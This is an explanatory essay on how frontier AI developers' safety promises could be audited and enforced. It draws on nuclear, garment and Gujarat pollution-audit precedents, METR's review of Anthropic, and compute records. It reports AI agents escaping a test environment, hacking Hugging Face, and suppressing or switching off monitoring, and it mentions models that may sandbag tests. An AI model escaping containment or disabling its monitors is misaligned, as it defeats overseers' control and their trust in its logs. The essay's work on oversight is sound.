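Independent inspection would be harder to copy. If Google lent engineers to inspect OpenAI, they would see training methods that OpenAI has strong reasons to keep secret. The oil spill commission raised the same worry about drilling companies. It also insisted that an inspection body stay separate from the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. The industry founded a safety centre within that institute anyway, after a disaster that had killed 11 workers. AI developers could avoid both problems by funding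 a permanent body that hired all its own inspectors and did no lobbying.

INPO can keep its grades secret because the NRC inspects the same plants and can act against them. The Accord had no such regulator behind it, so it published its reports, which let unions, journalists and customers apply pressure. The White House Accord has INPO's secrecy but no regulator, so a finding that reaches only a company's own board may lead to no action.

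AI developers do face some outside threat besides the state laws. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models, using unspecified criteria. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell which precautions would satisfy them. Utilities had published rules to follow and could expect the NRC to enforce them for decades.

Government supervision doesn't help much if companies can ignore it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others failed to foresee how much a fall in house prices could hurt them.

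### Could Nvidia or a landlord be the enforcer?

A nuclear insurer cares how well a utility runs its reactor because an accident can wreck the insured plant. Three Mile Island's owner lost a reactor after about three months of commercial service. But when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, nobody reported damage to the data centre they were running in. A data centre's owner and its fire insurer have little financial reason to ask about the model inside.

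Nvidia is more exposed because it has guaranteed up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. It could act like the nuclear insurer by charging OpenAI more for the guarantee after a bad inspection. An extra quarter of a percentage point a year on the full amount would come to about $263 million, close to the $275 million that a month's delay might cost at a one-gigawatt site. But the nuclear insurer, unlike Nvidia, doesn't also sell equipment to the companies it covers, and its member utilities would share the cost of one member's carelessness.

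Nvidia and SB Energy would have less leverage over AI developers than the clothing brands had over their factories. H&M could drop one factory and buy shirts from hundreds of others, but SB Energy can't easily drop its main tenant. Nvidia has more choice of customers, but developers also have some choice of suppliers, and Anthropic already uses Google's chips. When chips were scarce, Nvidia could supply developers that had passed an inspection first, without refusing anyone or losing sales.

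Most proposals for AI would make an industry body the enforcer instead. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that such bodies can serve an important function. RAND sketches a consortium that would certify companies' security. Lawfare has published a case for copying FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. FINRA can put a broker out of business by expelling it, but only because federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join. Without such a law, a consortium would depend on customers caring whether a company had its certificate.

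Those customers are the closest match for the clothing brands. Banks, hospitals and government departments buy models from developers that compete for their business, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell other companies' models. A few dozen of them could sign a contract that commits them to buy only from developers that accept independent inspection, and that gives a union or a safety nonprofit the right to enforce it. They would have to accept a worse model whenever the best one failed inspection, and the harm they prevented might have affected other people instead of them. The clothing brands agreed to something similar only after people found their labels in the rubble of Rana Plaza.

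## Can outsiders tell whether a promise is being kept?

A hospital that agreed to buy only inspected AI models would depend on the inspectors, just as the clothing brands depended on engineers who could recognise a failing column. To check a promise about model safety, inspectors need access to the model, the company's internal records and staff who can explain them. They also need a standard to judge against, because without one they can offer only an opinion, even with full access. Finally, they need the freedom to publish their results. Otherwise they can report a breach only to the company, which may already know about it.

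### Checking the procedures and testing the model

An audit of procedures checks whether a company does what it says it does, such as running its monitors on every test. Finding out whether the model is dangerous, for instance whether it can help a novice grow a pathogen, requires testing the model itself. The White House Accord promises only an audit of procedures, which a company with weak rules could pass.

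Such an audit can be superficial or thorough. California alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI would have passed an audit that checked only whether monitoring was switched on, but failed one that checked whether the monitoring could stop an escaped agent.

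The more searching kind of audit tests controls by attacking them. In October, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results, according to METR's *Updates*.

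Auditors also can't assume that a company's logs are complete, even if its staff are honest. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. An auditor would want a copy of the logs that the models can't access.

### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty

Most of what the public knows about failed controls comes from the companies. California alleges that by the time the state sued in November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80.

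No court has tested the allegation, and the gap could have innocent explanations. Many of the incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have grouped several escapes into one public report. But anyone who judged OpenAI's testing by its public disclosures would have badly underestimated how often it lost control, and would have had no way to notice the mistake. The larger number became public after an Attorney General who can demand documents started asking questions.

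Counting disclosures is also an unfair way to compare companies. A developer that looks hard for escaped agents and reports them all will seem more careless than one that never looks. An auditor could correct for this by applying the same definition of an incident to every company's logs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest outside look at a frontier developer so far was METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

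METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top. METR could share its main conclusions freely and tell readers which ones rested on redacted evidence. But the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la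 IA* (2026) reported.

The redactions matter because METR had already found that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one, a discrepancy that readers of the public version could not have discovered. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and added that the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

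### Thresholds are hard to judge even from inside

A factor of two is important because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at AI that can compress two years of progress into one. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

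These measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The answer also depends on the baseline period. Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024, whereas METR compared recent progress with a later period in which progress may have been unusually slow. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Employees answering informal polls thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's view of what might hold progress back changed several times as it received more data.

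On 10 November Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it had met the threshold. It based that decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, even though two expert teams had worked from much the same data for months.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem, because a failed attempt can't prove that a model is safe. A model that fails to design a pathogen may be incapable of it, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions, or it may have recognised the test and held back.

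An outsider can judge whether a company's reasoning supports its conclusion even without knowing the true level of risk. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring the danger. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies. This is a good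 argument against treating a clean audit as proof of safety, but some promises, such as monitoring every test, are precise enough to check today.

### How much secrecy is reasonable

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Publishing those details might therefore worsen the danger METR was investigating.

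The argument for secrecy is convincing for training methods, which rivals could copy. It is much less convincing for facts like how many tests ran without a monitor, which would embarrass a company without helping anyone build a better model. But the company decides which facts are too sensitive to disclose, and it has an interest in withholding embarrassing ones.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reported that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report researchers were preparing on the Hugging Face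 attack, though the researchers said their main conclusions survived.

Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons.

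Outside access also creates a security risk, because attackers can steal from an evaluator's laptop too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a digital key that let them run up bills on public models. In May, other attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. This risk is a good reason to make evaluators work on the company's own machines, as METR's six now do, but not a strong reason to exclude them, since many Anthropic employees need the same access.

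An official could also read the unredacted findings without exposing trade secrets to the public. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena METR's full report, and California's experts want auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings. Either would let someone with no financial stake in Anthropic check whether the redactions covered trade secrets or embarrassing findings, but both require government power.

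### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Even an auditor with full access may choose to overlook problems if the company being audited pays for the audit. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested what happened when plants stopped hiring their own auditors.

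The usual system had several formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But proper measurements at a typical plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

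The experiment put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

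Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules made a false report of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them. The auditors had therefore misreported to satisfy the plants that paid them, not because they were incompetent.

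The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Honest audits had this effect because the regulator could act on the results. It reserved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants and could have their electricity cut off.

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, experiment | White House Accord | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
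| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The company | METR's donors |
| Who repeats the checks | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who gets the findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The company's own board committee | The public, after redactions |

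The Accord's arrangement is close to Gujarat's usual system but without the regulator. AI auditors won't necessarily lie. A famous accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution consultancy, and the experiment tested only one industry in one state. Duflo and colleagues also made all their changes at once, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. But a developer that can drop its auditor next year has the same power over that auditor as a Gujarati plant had over its own.

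METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment. It relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, although developers give it free use of their models. It still depends on being invited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any company in a pilot covering several developers early in 2026 could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic, which has nonetheless kept inviting it back and has expanded its access. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a developer with more to hide could invite somebody else.

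### Designing a better audit

The Accord's six signatories could copy the Gujarat experiment without waiting for Congress. Each could pay into a common fund, and a university or foundation could use it to assign auditors from a list of qualified bodies. A second team could repeat a fifth of the checks without warning. The companies would probably resist admitting auditors they hadn't chosen, on grounds of secrecy, and there may not yet be enough skilled auditors.

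Repeat checks would work well for procedures. Suppose a company promises to monitor all its test runs but misses 5%. An auditor who examined 60 runs at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that wasn't monitored, even if the company had done thousands of runs. Repeat checks are less useful for judging a model's dangerous abilities, because two good teams may honestly reach different conclusions about the same model, whereas two engineers in Gujarat could put the same instrument in the same chimney.

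Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. The Decoder reports that the nonprofit has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who want more accountability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper AVERI led, proposes that auditors use secure access to private information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would also judge developers' practices against outside standards, so a company with weak rules couldn't pass merely by following them.

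The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest, which it recommends as a baseline for frontier AI, is an audit over a limited period. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if someone is trying to deceive them. Duflo and colleagues noticed a weakness of limited audits when they studied plants in Gujarat. The plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. An AI developer could likewise switch on every monitor for the week of an audit.

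AVERI's proposal would also have auditors examine models a company uses only internally, its information security, and how its leaders make safety decisions. The Accord requires controls during training but sets no level of assurance, so two companies could both announce on 31 December that they had hired an auditor, even if they had commissioned very different audits. Brundage hopes that insurers and business customers will demand proper audits if governments don't. Insurers and customers could start by asking which level of assurance a developer's auditor had reached.

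### What the owner of the computers can see

An auditor who samples a company's test runs needs a complete list of them, but the company could leave off the embarrassing ones. The owner of the computers has its own records. Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that computing providers could keep such records and help verify what their customers reported.

How much an infrastructure partner can see depends on its role. As the cloud operator at Abilene, Oracle should know who its customer is, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. SB Energy won't operate the computers in Ohio, so it may see little more than how much electricity they use. When Google or Microsoft trains a model in its own data centre, there is no separate owner to ask.

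Usage records can show the maximum possible size of a training run. Suppose a cluster needs twelve days at full speed to reach the threshold in California's law. If the records show that a customer used it for only ten days, the customer can't have crossed the threshold on that cluster. If they show thirty days, the customer may have trained one large model or several small ones, or run models for its own users. It could also have split a training run between sites with different owners, none of whom would see the total.

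Electricity use is poor evidence that a developer has paused training. A developer that stops training can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, so the site will keep drawing power. Data traffic between the chips gives some clues, because conventional training makes thousands of them exchange results in sync. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

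Computing use is also a poor measure of danger. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so someone watching only the company's computing use could have missed the change that METR considered most important. Two training runs of the same size can also produce models that differ in whether they will help build a weapon.

Infrastructure partners would be most useful for finding developers that have promised nothing. A cloud company that checks its customers' identities would notice if an unknown firm rented enough chips to train a frontier model, which an auditor chosen by OpenAI or Anthropic would not see. The cloud company would need only a record of who rented how many chips and for how long, which it already needs for billing. It wouldn't have to look inside customers' work, which it could reasonably object to because banks and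 hospitals trust it with private data on the understanding that it doesn't look.
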